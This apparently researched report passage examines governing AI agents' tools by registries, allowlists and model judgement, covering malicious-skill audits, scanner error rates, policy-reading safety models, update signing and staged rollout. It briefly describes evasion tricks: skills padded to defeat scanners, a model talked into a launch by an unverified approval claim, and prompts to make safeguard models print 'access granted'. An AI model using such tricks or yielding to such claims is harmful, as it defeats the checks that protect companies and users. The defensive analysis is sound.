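The audits of 2026 disagree widely about how many skills are malicious. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824 among more than 10,700 skills, or just under 8%. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, found 49 that were likely malicious, or about 2%. Snyk (2026), a security company, reported a critical flaw in 13% of 3,984 skills, but a flaw may be an honest mistake by the skill's author.

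Larger studies that covered more registries found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and judged only 95 to be malicious, which lowers the rate to just under 0.1%. They judged the rest to be harmless, merely risky or of uncertain intent. Neither rate includes malicious skills that the original scan missed.

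Malicious skills also continued to get past the checks. In March 2026 Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, 230 of them on ClawHub. Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills still available. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the original campaign. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of these and gave no result for the other. A third got through because its author had padded a file until it was too large for many scanners to process. The last two were financial schemes with no conventional malware. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

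It is hard to tell from these figures how much the VirusTotal step helped, because ClawHub grew more than tenfold in the meantime and the auditors used different methods and definitions of "malicious".

### Why most alarms can be wrong

The share of skills that are malicious, known as the base rate, has a large effect on how far anyone should trust an alarm. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of bad skills that a scanner catches and *f* the share of good skills that it wrongly flags. The share of its alarms that are right is then

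*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A hypothetical scanner catches 95% of bad skills, wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and checks 10,000 skills. If 12% are bad, as in Koi's first audit, it catches 1,140 of the 1,200 bad skills and flags 176 of the 8,800 good ones, so about 87% of its 1,316 alarms are right. If only 0.1% are bad, it catches nine or ten of the ten bad skills but flags about 200 of the 9,990 good ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are right.

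The table applies the same formula to this scanner and to three that Yang and colleagues tested. The error rates are assumed in the first row and measured in the others.

| Scanner | Bad skills caught | Good skills flagged | Alarms that are right, 12% bad | Alarms that are right, 0.1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 95% | 2% | 87% | 4.5% |
| skill-vetter (language model) | 93.0% | 6.3% | 67% | 1.5% |
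| skill-scanner (rules and language model) | 95.1% | 17.8% | 42% | 0.5% |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | 85.1% | 50.4% | 19% | 0.2% |

ClawHub's own rules may still have this problem, even though they flagged none of the 591 harmless skills in the test. A scanner with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. If ClawHub's rules had that rate and 0.1% of skills were bad, more than 98% of their alarms would be wrong, because the rules catch so few bad skills.

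The scan by Wang and colleagues shows the effect in practice. On a test set in which half the skills were malicious, 95% of their scanner's alarms were right. Across the seven registries, the scanner flagged 620 skills, of which only 400 (65%) were malicious. In the test, it had wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the registries, but it raised only 220. Error rates from a test set may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a real registry, and the last column of the table may be too pessimistic.

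The number of alarms also determines what a maintainer can do about them. Two of the researchers checked all 620 flagged skills by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Yang and colleagues found that NVIDIA's SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 ClawHub skills for which they had its results. That is about 38,700 skills, too many to check easily by hand. If one skill in a thousand were malicious, at least 99.7% of those warnings would be wrong, even if SkillSpector had flagged every malicious one. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

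### Ordinary tools put to harmful use

In odds form, the formula shows that a match multiplies the odds that a skill is bad by *s*/*f*. For the assumed scanner this ratio is 47.5, which is strong evidence, but a skill that starts at odds of one to 999 is still probably harmless after a match. Many of the properties that scanners look for are far weaker evidence. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one rule for detecting undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones, so a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

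One of the financial schemes that Unit 42 found on ClawHub has almost no property that distinguishes it from a legitimate skill. The skill offered advice on banks and brokerages. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. Many legitimate comparison services work in much the same way. Little in the skill's code would identify it as a scheme, and the main objection is that users thought they were getting impartial advice. A check on whether a skill does what it claims might catch this one, but the publisher could then pass the check by mentioning the commissions in the description.

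Even that check is useless for an ordinary tool. Suppose a company approves a skill that copies files to online storage. One employee's agent uses it every night to back up a project. Another employee, who is about to join a competitor, has an agent use it to copy the customer list to a private account. The skill has the same hash, name, publisher and code both times, and it works as described. Any entry that matches it in one case also matches it in the other, so the ratio is exactly 1 and a match is no evidence of harmful use. The maintainer can either ban the skill, which also stops the backups, or leave it approved and miss the theft.

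The two cases differ only in who made the request, which files they chose and where the files went. The company could therefore list approved storage accounts as well as approved skills, if its gateway can read the destination of each transfer. This would stop the copy to the private account, but not an employee who copies the customer list to an approved account and then shares it with the competitor from there. To catch that, a person or a model that reads a written policy would have to judge what the transfer was for.

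## Whether to refuse what is not listed, and when to use judgement instead

Before drawing up a list, a registry's designers have to choose the default, which is what happens to an item the list does not mention. They also have to decide whether to use a list at all or have a person or a model judge each case.

### Choosing the default

A company that refuses everything unlisted will turn away some harmless tools, and one that allows everything unlisted will let in some harmful ones. Let *p* be the chance that an unlisted item is harmful, *H* the loss if the company allows it and it is harmful, and *B* the loss if the company refuses it and it is harmless. Allowing the item costs *pH* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is better when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

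*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If refusing a harmless tool costs $50 in lost time and cleaning up after a harmful one costs $50,000, the company should refuse unlisted tools when more than about 0.1% of them (50/50,050) are harmful. If the cleanup would cost $500, perhaps because the agent can reach only test data, the threshold rises to 50/550, or about 9%.

In the audits of skill registries described earlier, estimates of the malicious share range from just under 0.1% to about 12%. With $50,000 at stake, the choice is about even at the lowest estimate, and refusal is better at the others. With $500 at stake, refusal is better only at the highest estimate.

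The company can also review a tool before deciding. In this example a review is never worth more than $50, because the company can always refuse the tool, which costs it $50. If 40 employees want the tool and would each lose $50 without it, a review costing up to $2,000 may make sense.

One difficulty is that *p* depends on the list the company already has. If a catalogue has 10,000 tools, 100 of them harmful, and a maintainer has approved 6,000 harmless ones, the 4,000 still unlisted include all 100 harmful tools, and *p* is 2.5%. If the maintainer has instead blocked 80 of the harmful tools, 20 of the 9,920 unlisted ones are harmful, and *p* is 0.2%. With *B* at $50 and *H* at $5,000, the threshold is about 1%, so under the formula the company with the allowlist should refuse unlisted tools and the company with the blocklist should allow them, which is what each already does.

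In *Agent Tool Allowlist*, Chi doubts that anyone can keep a good enough blocklist of agent tools. It would require complete knowledge of what is dangerous, quick curation and stable tool names, and Chi thinks none of these is available for agents. (Archestra, which published the article, sells a product that refuses unlisted tools by default.) Unstable names are a problem for allowlists too, because a tool that changes under an approved name stays approved. The point about knowledge is stronger, because a team can check the few dozen tools it uses but not every tool it might encounter.

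Chi concedes that an allowlist slows people down, but says that some friction is intended and that approving a safe tool should take minutes. Chi also suggests starting the list with the tools that agents called in the past week. This keeps early disruption low, but it will approve any harmful tool already in use unless someone examines each tool.

The formula also assumes that one party bears both losses. A security team takes the blame for a breach but may hardly notice the hours its colleagues lose. If it counts only $5 of each $50 lost, then with *H* at $500 its threshold falls from 9% to 1%. A marketplace has the opposite incentive. If it bears 1% of a $50,000 loss, it will treat *H* as $500 and allow tools with up to a 9% chance of being harmful.

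A trial period can correct part of the security team's bias. The "would have been blocked" report that Google Cloud recommends lets a company count the harmless calls it is about to refuse, but not the tools that employees never tried because they expected a refusal.

Refusing unlisted tools by default favours suppliers who are already listed. A newcomer has to persuade an administrator before anyone can try its tool, and few employees will ask for a tool they have never used. The owner of the gateway can also exempt its own services. Google's *Driving Developer Excellence* describes a set-up that automatically allows essential Google-managed services, because the gateway would otherwise block calls that agents make to their own platform. That is a sound technical reason, but a competitor's service still needs a policy that allows it.

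### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as "drive at a safe speed", leaves much of that decision to a judge, who later applies it to the facts. A registry entry that names a file or a tool is a rule. The EU's list of banned AI practices is partly a standard, since a court must still decide what counts as social scoring.

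Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. A rule is created once, while a standard has to be applied afresh in every case, so rules are worth creating when the same situation recurs often. People are also more likely to act as a rule intends if they can find out what it requires at little cost.

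Refunds are an example of a recurring action. If a sound refund rule costs a company $20,000 to work out, and an employee's judgement costs $4 per refund, the rule pays for itself after 5,000 refunds. An agent that handles 1,000 a day reaches that number in five days. But the same agent might also ask to transfer the company's web domain to a buyer, which may happen once in ten years. A rule for that would not be worth $20,000, so a manager should look at the facts and decide.

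Models that can read a written policy have changed this calculation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models apply the content policy of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 posts. Using Google's Gemini 3.5 cost $26 to $49, or about a cent per post, depending on how much of the policy it was given. At one cent per refund, the $20,000 rule would take two million refunds, or more than five years, to recover its cost.

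Errors can cancel most of that saving. If the model makes one more error per hundred refunds than the rule would, and each error costs $50, judgement costs 51 cents per refund instead of one cent. The rule then pays for itself in about 40 days.

### The case for lists

The case for governing AI by list rests on four premises: predictability, equal treatment, speed and audit.

A list is predictable because a developer can check whether it permits a tool before building on that tool. The maintainer may change the list a week later, but anyone with access can see what changed and when, whereas a model's verdict can change when nothing else has. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models a safety policy and records of agents' actions, and asked whether each record was safe. When they repeated an identical request with the randomness setting at zero,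 pairs of answers disagreed 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the model.

A lookup also applies the same rule to a large company and a lone programmer, but they may not have had the same chance of getting listed. A programmer who can't afford the paperwork gets the same refusal as a malware author. Defenders of lists can reply that outsiders can at least check who is on a published list and who is missing, which is much harder with thousands of separate judgements. But outsiders can't check the private lists that many companies keep.

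Speed matters because an agent may make many calls in a minute. A simple lookup takes a fraction of a second, while Gemma 4, one of the better open models in the Bluesky test, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. But a fast lookup helps little if the maintainer takes a week to add an entry and attackers exploit the delay. An allowlist prevents this by refusing new tools until someone approves them, but harmless new tools then have to wait too.

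If a log records the matching entry and the version of the list, an outside auditor can repeat the lookup and confirm that the entry matched, though not that it was justified. A model that uses judgement can write out its reasons, but these are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, label text according to a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the models' written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect that policy. An auditor who relies on the explanation may therefore be checking something other than what produced the verdict.

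### The case against lists

Critics object that lists ignore context, cannot deal with dual use, invite evasion by rewording and block too much.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) shows why context matters with the example of a translation system that makes many mistakes. Such a system may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents, and this difference is hard to capture in general rules. The paper also examines 77 clauses that restrict how people may use a model, taken from seven AI licences, and finds that nearly all of them simply prohibit a use.

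Rules need not be so crude. Kaplow treats the level of detail in a law as a separate question from whether lawmakers fix its content in advance. An entry could permit the translation system for chat and refuse it for prescriptions. But the gateway would then have to recognise prescriptions, and if a model does this, applying the entry depends on the model's judgement.

The file-copying skill described earlier is an example of dual use, since it worked equally well for backups and for theft. A company can reduce the risk of misuse by listing users as well as tools, such as by approving a password cracker only for its security team, but a dishonest tester or a thief with a stolen account would still be allowed to use it. Judgement may not do much better, since a thief can offer a plausible purpose.

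Evasion by rewording is a serious problem for blocklists but much less so for allowlists, because a renamed tool is unlisted and therefore refused. Wording can also mislead a model that relies on judgement. In an example from Google Cloud's published drafting advice, a policy forbids an agent to launch a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. A model blocks the launch at first, then allows it once the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget. No one in the example confirms this with the vice-president. A dishonest employee could type the same sentence, but a lookup in a register of approvals would find no record.

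OpenAI also tested whether a user could get its policy-reading models to print "access granted" against their instructions. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller in 51%. OpenAI ran this test with the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the figures may not carry over to labelling. They are still a reason not to make such a model the only control on access.

Overblocking, *B* in the formula, occurs under an allowlist every time someone needs a harmless tool that nobody has reviewed. Models overblock too. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Meta's safety model Llama Guard, using its built-in categories, flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news media and government bodies. Human reviewers had found none of those posts harmful. The share fell to 4.5% when the model used Bluesky's policy instead. Critics of lists can fairly say that better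 instructions improve a model's verdicts on every case at once, while the maintainer of an allowlist has to add harmless tools one by one.

### One written policy, read by many models

A central body can also publish a written policy instead of a list, which each user's model interprets at every decision. The policy can cover cases nobody foresaw, and the body still controls the text.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025 for anyone to download and run. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes six ready-made policies it added for these models in March 2026, on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt, extend and translate the policies. That is sensible for an individual product, but after a year of editing there may be hundreds of different policies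 with the same origin.

OpenAI measured accuracy by giving a model several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 52.2% for a similar model that OpenAI uses internally. The measure is severe. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each would score about 46%. On two public test sets the models did better, with F1 scores of about 83% and 79% to 80%. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught.)

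OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. This fits Kaplow's argument, because training the classifier takes a large one-time effort, which makes sense for a harm that recurs constantly.

The Bluesky study allows a comparison with Bluesky's live moderation system, which combines automated labelling with human moderators. The table gives results for 1,000 random posts, with the models reading the full written policy.

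| System | Flags that were right | Harmful posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |

The models caught about five times as many harmful posts, but roughly half or more of their flags were wrong. Only 2.7% of the posts were harmful, so classifying a few posts differently would change these scores. The researchers, not professional moderators, decided which posts were harmful.

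Google's semantic governance policies apply the same idea to tool calls. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the gateway sends each proposed call to a policy engine, along with the conversation and the company's written rules. A language model in the engine reads the rules without translating them into code. By default, it checks that the call fits the user's request and complies with the rules. If either check fails, the engine removes the call and returns a reason. In one example, the rule bars automated refunds above $75, and the engine stops a refund of $89. The overview contains no accuracy figures.

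A refund limit of $75 is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and ordinary code could enforce it without error. Google's drafting advice to customers recommends hard numbers like this one, and lists "too expensive" and "a reasonable amount of time" as wording that fails. The more closely a company follows this advice, the less it needs a model to interpret the resulting rules. The model seems most useful for what code cannot easily check, such as whether sending an email has anything to do with a request to summarise a calendar.

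### Whether one text is still one rule

Two systems that read the same policy usually apply the same rule, but not reliably in close cases. When Weng and colleagues gave the four smaller models they tested the same policy and cases, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts. Agreement on everyday cases is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately filled half of their main test set with ambiguous cases, which make up only about 10% of the source collection.

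The models do follow the policy text. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". But some verdicts also changed when the meaning stayed the same. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. GPT-5.6, a larger model, showed no change beyond that variation, although 31% of the changes it did make were on clear cases under rewordings that kept the meaning.

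In another of their tests, adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly toward "unsafe". Some of those verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun anyway. Still, a registry maintainer who changes only a policy's version number may also change what it forbids.

In the Bluesky study, models that reached different verdicts tended to rely on different clauses. For a crude post, one model would cite the definition of rudeness and another would cite the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers reviewed the cases that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Some of these disagreements come from gaps in the policy rather than errors by a model.

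A shared text probably still helps a lot. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) found that when four models described their own safety rules, they gave the same type of rule, such as absolute or dependent on context, in only 5 of 45 categories. This figure measures agreement on types of rule, while those of Weng and colleagues measure agreement on verdicts in particular cases, so they are not directly comparable.

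Courts have the same problem with statutes, and they limit it through appeals and precedent. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that developers who train models on written principles have no comparable safeguards. He and colleagues tried rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models which method of interpretation to use, testing both on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Both made a panel of models more consistent, though a panel can agree on a wrong reading.

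Following precedent can be hard for AI models. Majumdar and colleagues gave models past moderation decisions in place of the detailed policy. With typical examples of each violation, Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the written policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60), but at 2.7 times the cost. When the researchers chose the past cases most similar to the post in question, as a lawyer would, most models did worse and flagged too many posts.

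A less expensive way for a maintainer to use decided cases would be to test models on them. It would publish a few hundred cases with the policy, and a company could use a model to enforce the policy only if the model got nearly all of them right. Models that passed might still disagree about unfamiliar cases, so a company should send unfamiliar cases to a person when a mistake would be serious.

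## How list updates reach running systems

A maintainer's decision does not affect an agent until the new version of the list reaches the enforcement point that checks the agent's calls. The update may arrive late or damaged, and an attacker may try to block it.

### Versions, signatures and expiry dates

The simplest safeguard is to number every version of the list. If a gateway holds version 412 and the maintainer has published version 415, the company can see that the gateway is three versions behind. But anyone who can tamper with the connection could send a false list with a higher number. The maintainer therefore signs each version, and the gateway checks the signature with a public key it already has.

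An attacker can still send a genuine list that is out of date. The Update Framework, a public specification for secure software updates, covers two such attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends a version older than the one the system has, which the system can refuse after comparing version numbers. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the version the system already has, so the system never receives a newer one. The Update Framework's *Security* states the principle that "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." Expiry dates limit freeze attacks because the system stops trusting a list that the maintainer has not renewed in time.

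The specification also divides signing among several keys. The maintainer keeps the most important ones offline and can require more than one signature for a change. An automated process uses a separate online key to frequently sign short statements of which version is current. A thief who stole only the online key could keep systems on an old list for a while, but could not add or remove entries.

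The maintainer has to choose how soon a list expires. With a limit of 24 hours, an attacker who blocks updates can keep a system on an old list for up to a day. A one-hour limit cuts that to an hour, but if the maintainer's signing system breaks down on a Saturday night, someone has an hour to repair it before every copy in use expires.

### Pinning and rollback

A company that has tested its agents against version 412 of the list may want to keep that version until it has tested a newer one. Version pinning lets it do so, but the company then misses every later correction. Its system keeps allowing tools that the maintainer has since added to a blocklist or removed from an allowlist. A possible compromise is to pin approvals but accept bans and removals immediately, though mistaken bans would then take effect just as quickly.

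Rollback is a deliberate return to an earlier version after a bad update. A system that rejects older versions cannot distinguish it from a rollback attack. The maintainer can avoid this problem by publishing the old contents under a new number, so that if version 415 is faulty, version 416 has the same entries as version 414. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers ended a worldwide outage in November 2025 in a similar way, by putting an earlier, working file into the queue from which its machines take updates.

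### Recording the version behind each decision

To repeat a lookup, an auditor needs to know which version of the list the gateway used. *Decision Logs* describes the records kept by Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests. Each record can contain the request, the result, the time and the revision of the policy that the program used.

Suppose a company's gateway refuses a supplier's tool at 14:10, and the supplier complains. The log shows that the gateway was using version 412 of the list. The maintainer had published version 413, which took the supplier off the blocklist, at 13:30. The supplier should therefore ask the company why its gateway was still using the old version 40 minutes later.

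The auditor also needs an archive of old versions, because the log identifies the revision but does not contain the whole list. The current copy may be misleading. In the MCP Registry, for instance, a server's status can change after publication. Pautsch and colleagues propose that a registry keep a permanent log of such changes, with the time and reason for each.

Logs can have gaps, too. Open Policy Agent drops records if decisions come faster than a limit the administrator has set. Administrators can also remove passwords and other sensitive details before storing a record. This is sensible, but it may leave an auditor without enough information to repeat the decision.

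### How long a new entry takes to work

The longest delay before a new entry takes effect is the sum of three times:

delay = review time + polling interval + cache lifetime.

The review time is how long the maintainer takes to decide on a report. The polling interval is how often a company's copy of the registry checks for changes, and the cache lifetime is how long a gateway may reuse an answer before checking again. Operators of downstream lists often poll hourly, which is Model Context Protocol's example interval for copies of its registry.

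If a review takes 30 minutes and the other two times are 60 minutes each, a report of a malicious tool may take 150 minutes to have any effect. A company with 1,000 agents that each make 10 calls a minute makes 1.5 million calls in that time, all under the old list. The table shows this figure under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Review | Polling | Cache | Longest delay | Calls under the old list |
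|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 30 min | 60 min | 60 min | 150 min | 1,500,000 |
| One more copy that polls hourly | 30 min | 120 min | 60 min | 210 min | 2,100,000 |
| Polling and cache cut to 5 minutes | 30 min | 5 min | 5 min | 40 min | 400,000 |
| The same, with the tool suspended before review | 0 min | 5 min | 5 min | 10 min | 100,000 |

These are worst cases. On average, an entry appears halfway through a polling interval and halfway through a cache lifetime, so the typical delay in the basic example is 90 minutes. Most of the calls are also harmless. If one call in 10,000 goes to the malicious tool, 150 of the 1.5 million calls are dangerous. That may still be too many, since a tool can steal passwords in a single call.

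Once systems poll the list frequently, review makes up most of the delay. The maintainer can suspend a tool first and review it afterwards, but then anyone can take a competitor's tool offline for half an hour by filing a false report.

Another approach is to make permissions expire quickly. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of agents with signed credentials that last less than five minutes. They say this allows revocation in under a second, which is a design goal, not a measured result. A system that checks only the expiry date could accept a revoked credential for almost five minutes, enough time for the 1,000 agents to make nearly 50,000 calls. Each agent would also need at least 288 new credentials a day, and would lose its permissions within minutes if the issuer went offline.

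### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a "sensor" that runs on customers' machines and watches for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company updated its sensor in two ways. New code went out in numbered releases. "Rapid Response Content", a set of patterns for recognising suspicious behaviour, went out separately so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike classed this content as data. It changed what the sensor looked for without changing the sensor's code, much as a new registry entry changes what an AI system may do without changing the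 system's code.

CrowdStrike's February 2024 sensor release introduced a template for patterns that involve named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests missed the error because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first patterns that CrowdStrike released to customers, in March and April, had the same wildcard and worked normally.

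On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had checked and passed both, but it was built on the same wrong assumption as the template, that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read an invalid memory address instead, and crashed Windows.

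According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. CrowdStrike had not released it in stages, so any online Windows machine with a recent sensor could receive it immediately. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) reports that about 8.5 million devices were affected. Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later but did not repair those already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to be back online.

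CrowdStrike's update failed because it was malformed, not because someone had misjudged what is harmful. CrowdStrike meant the new patterns to gather information about possible attack techniques, but the sensor crashed before it could classify anything. McAfee's faulty 2010 update, by contrast, loaded properly and then identified a healthy Windows file as a virus. An expert reviewing what CrowdStrike's patterns were meant to detect might have found nothing wrong, but loading them on one ordinary Windows computer would very likely have exposed the fault.

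### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the code so that the sensor supplies all 21 values, and made the sensor check the list's length before reading from it. It also added a check during the software build to prevent a mismatch between the number of fields in a template and in its code. The Content Validator was due to get a similar check by 19 August. New tests use a specific value in every field, and CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern. Previously, it relied largely on testing the first pattern of each kind.

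These fixes mostly address the mistake that caused the outage. Staged rollout also limits the damage from unforeseen mistakes. CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups, and waits at each step to see whether anything goes wrong. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

Customers can now choose where and when to install Rapid Response Content. Before the outage, they had this choice only for the sensor's code, which they could keep one or two versions behind the latest release. Customers who did so still received the faulty content, and their machines crashed if they were running sensor version 7.11 or later.

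This control lets a hospital, for example, try new content on a few office computers before it reaches the wards. But while the hospital waits, its other machines are unprotected against any attack the content describes. If most customers wait, there will also be fewer machines on which a fault can show up early.

### The case for and against staging

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a representative 1% of the machines and waited at least 78 minutes, the outage would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Automatic crash reports might have reduced the number further by alerting the company sooner. The sample would have had to include Windows machines with recent sensors, since the file did not harm Macs or Linux computers.

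Google made a similar mistake the following year. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report on a failure in the service that checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorised and within their quotas. Google had released new code for this service region by region, but nothing triggered the faulty part during the rollout. On 12 June 2025 someone entered a policy with blank fields, and the system copied it worldwide within seconds. The service crashed in every region when it read the blank fields.

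Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, but one of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. A statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* says Google would have caught the fault in staging if the new code had been behind a switch that turns features on gradually. Google has since promised to copy such data in steps, even where the business would like it to update everywhere at once.

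The main argument against staging is that it delays protection. Suppose a maintainer sends each update to 1% of systems, then to 10%, 50% and all of them, with two hours between steps. Half of the systems get the update six hours late, and the average delay is about 4.8 hours. For the company with 1,000 agents, that average delay would mean nearly 2.9 million more calls under the old list. Attackers can use this time, particularly if they can learn what the maintainer has discovered from the first systems to receive an entry.

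Whether staging an update is worth the delay depends on how often updates are faulty and how much damage they do. If one update in 2,000 is faulty and would cost $10 million if everyone received it at once, but only $100,000 if the maintainer caught it in the first stage, staging saves an average of $4,950 per update. That is more than the delay is likely to cost for a routine change. The delay may cost far more when attackers are already using a tool, but the maintainer can shorten the stages to a few minutes rather than skip them, since even a short first stage would probably reveal a file that crashes every machine.

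Cloudflare now favours releasing even urgent data in stages. Its outage of 18 November 2025 began with a file that helps its network recognise bots. Cloudflare regenerated this file every few minutes and sent it to all its machines, because attackers change their tactics quickly. A database change more than doubled the number of rows. The file then exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles customers' traffic. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes how the company now releases such files gradually and automatically reverses any that cause trouble. For one of its systems, it updates free customers first, so they bear more of the risk.

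Staging is much better at catching malformed updates than wrong entries. If an update crashes every system, one machine in the first stage is enough to reveal it. But suppose a maintainer wrongly blocks a harmless tool that five of a company's 1,000 agents use. A first stage of 1% contains ten agents, and there is about a 95% chance that none of them uses the tool. In that case, the update would appear to work and go out to everyone.

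### When the registry cannot be reached

A gateway that cannot get an answer from the registry can either continue as if the answer were favourable (failing open) or stop (failing closed). Amp's coding agent, for example, fails closed. Browser makers have faced the same choice for many years.

A website's certificate links the site's name to a public key, so a browser can tell it has reached the right site. If someone steals the matching private key, the site's owner can ask the certificate authority that issued the certificate to revoke it. Browsers could check for revocation by querying the authority about each certificate they encountered, using a system called OCSP. The authority returned a signed response, typically valid for a few days.

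ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains why browsers accepted a certificate when a revocation check got no answer. Certificate authorities' servers were sometimes down. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocked the check until the guest had logged in, and the login page often needed a certificate too. If browsers had failed closed, anyone who overwhelmed an authority's servers with traffic could also have taken down the websites that relied on that authority. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* adds that the authorities had neglected their servers while few browsers used them, and that failing open had become the norm by the time the service improved.

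Failing open made the checks nearly useless against attackers with stolen keys. To use a stolen key, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic to the website, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares the checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who could not block the check could still save a favourable answer from before the revocation and present it until it expired.

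A check that fails open is still useful when the attacker cannot interfere with it. ImperialViolet gives the example of a malicious program sent by email, whose sender usually has no control over the recipient's internet connection. Someone who uploads a malicious skill to a marketplace is in much the same position, so a live lookup would catch many such skills even if the gateway failed open. It would be far weaker against an attacker already inside the company's network.

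The live checks also took time and reduced privacy, since each one told the authority which website somebody was visiting. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason the certificate authority Let's Encrypt shut down its service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. If a registry answered a live query for every tool call, its operator would similarly learn which tools each company uses and when.

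Browsers have instead moved towards keeping a list of revoked certificates on the user's own machine. An attacker who wants to hide a revocation must then block updates continuously from the moment the certificate is revoked, not just during the attack. To save space, Chrome's list was incomplete from the start. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, it covers about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Chrome's developers had hoped to include urgent revocations and omit administrative ones, but about half of all revocations come without a stated reason, so nobody can reliably tell which are urgent.

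Firefox now stores a compressed list of all revocations recorded in public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours. The updates use about 300 kilobytes of data a day, and storing the list has made connections faster. Because Firefox already holds the full list, it seldom has to handle a certificate whose status it can't check. This brings it closer to Mozilla's aim, stated in *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, of failing closed "to the greatest extent possible".

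An agent registry could copy this design easily. A 32-byte hash for each of the MCP Registry's roughly 24,000 servers would take up less than 800 kilobytes. Every gateway could therefore keep a complete list and check it even when the registry was offline.

Cloudflare now does something similar with its configuration files. If a new file is unusable, its systems go back to the last one that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". They fail open or closed only if they have no working file, and Cloudflare has decided in advance which is better in each case. The November outage showed the need for this, when an older version of its software kept running despite the bad file and gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots then blocked many legitimate visitors.

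### An agent in the middle of a payment

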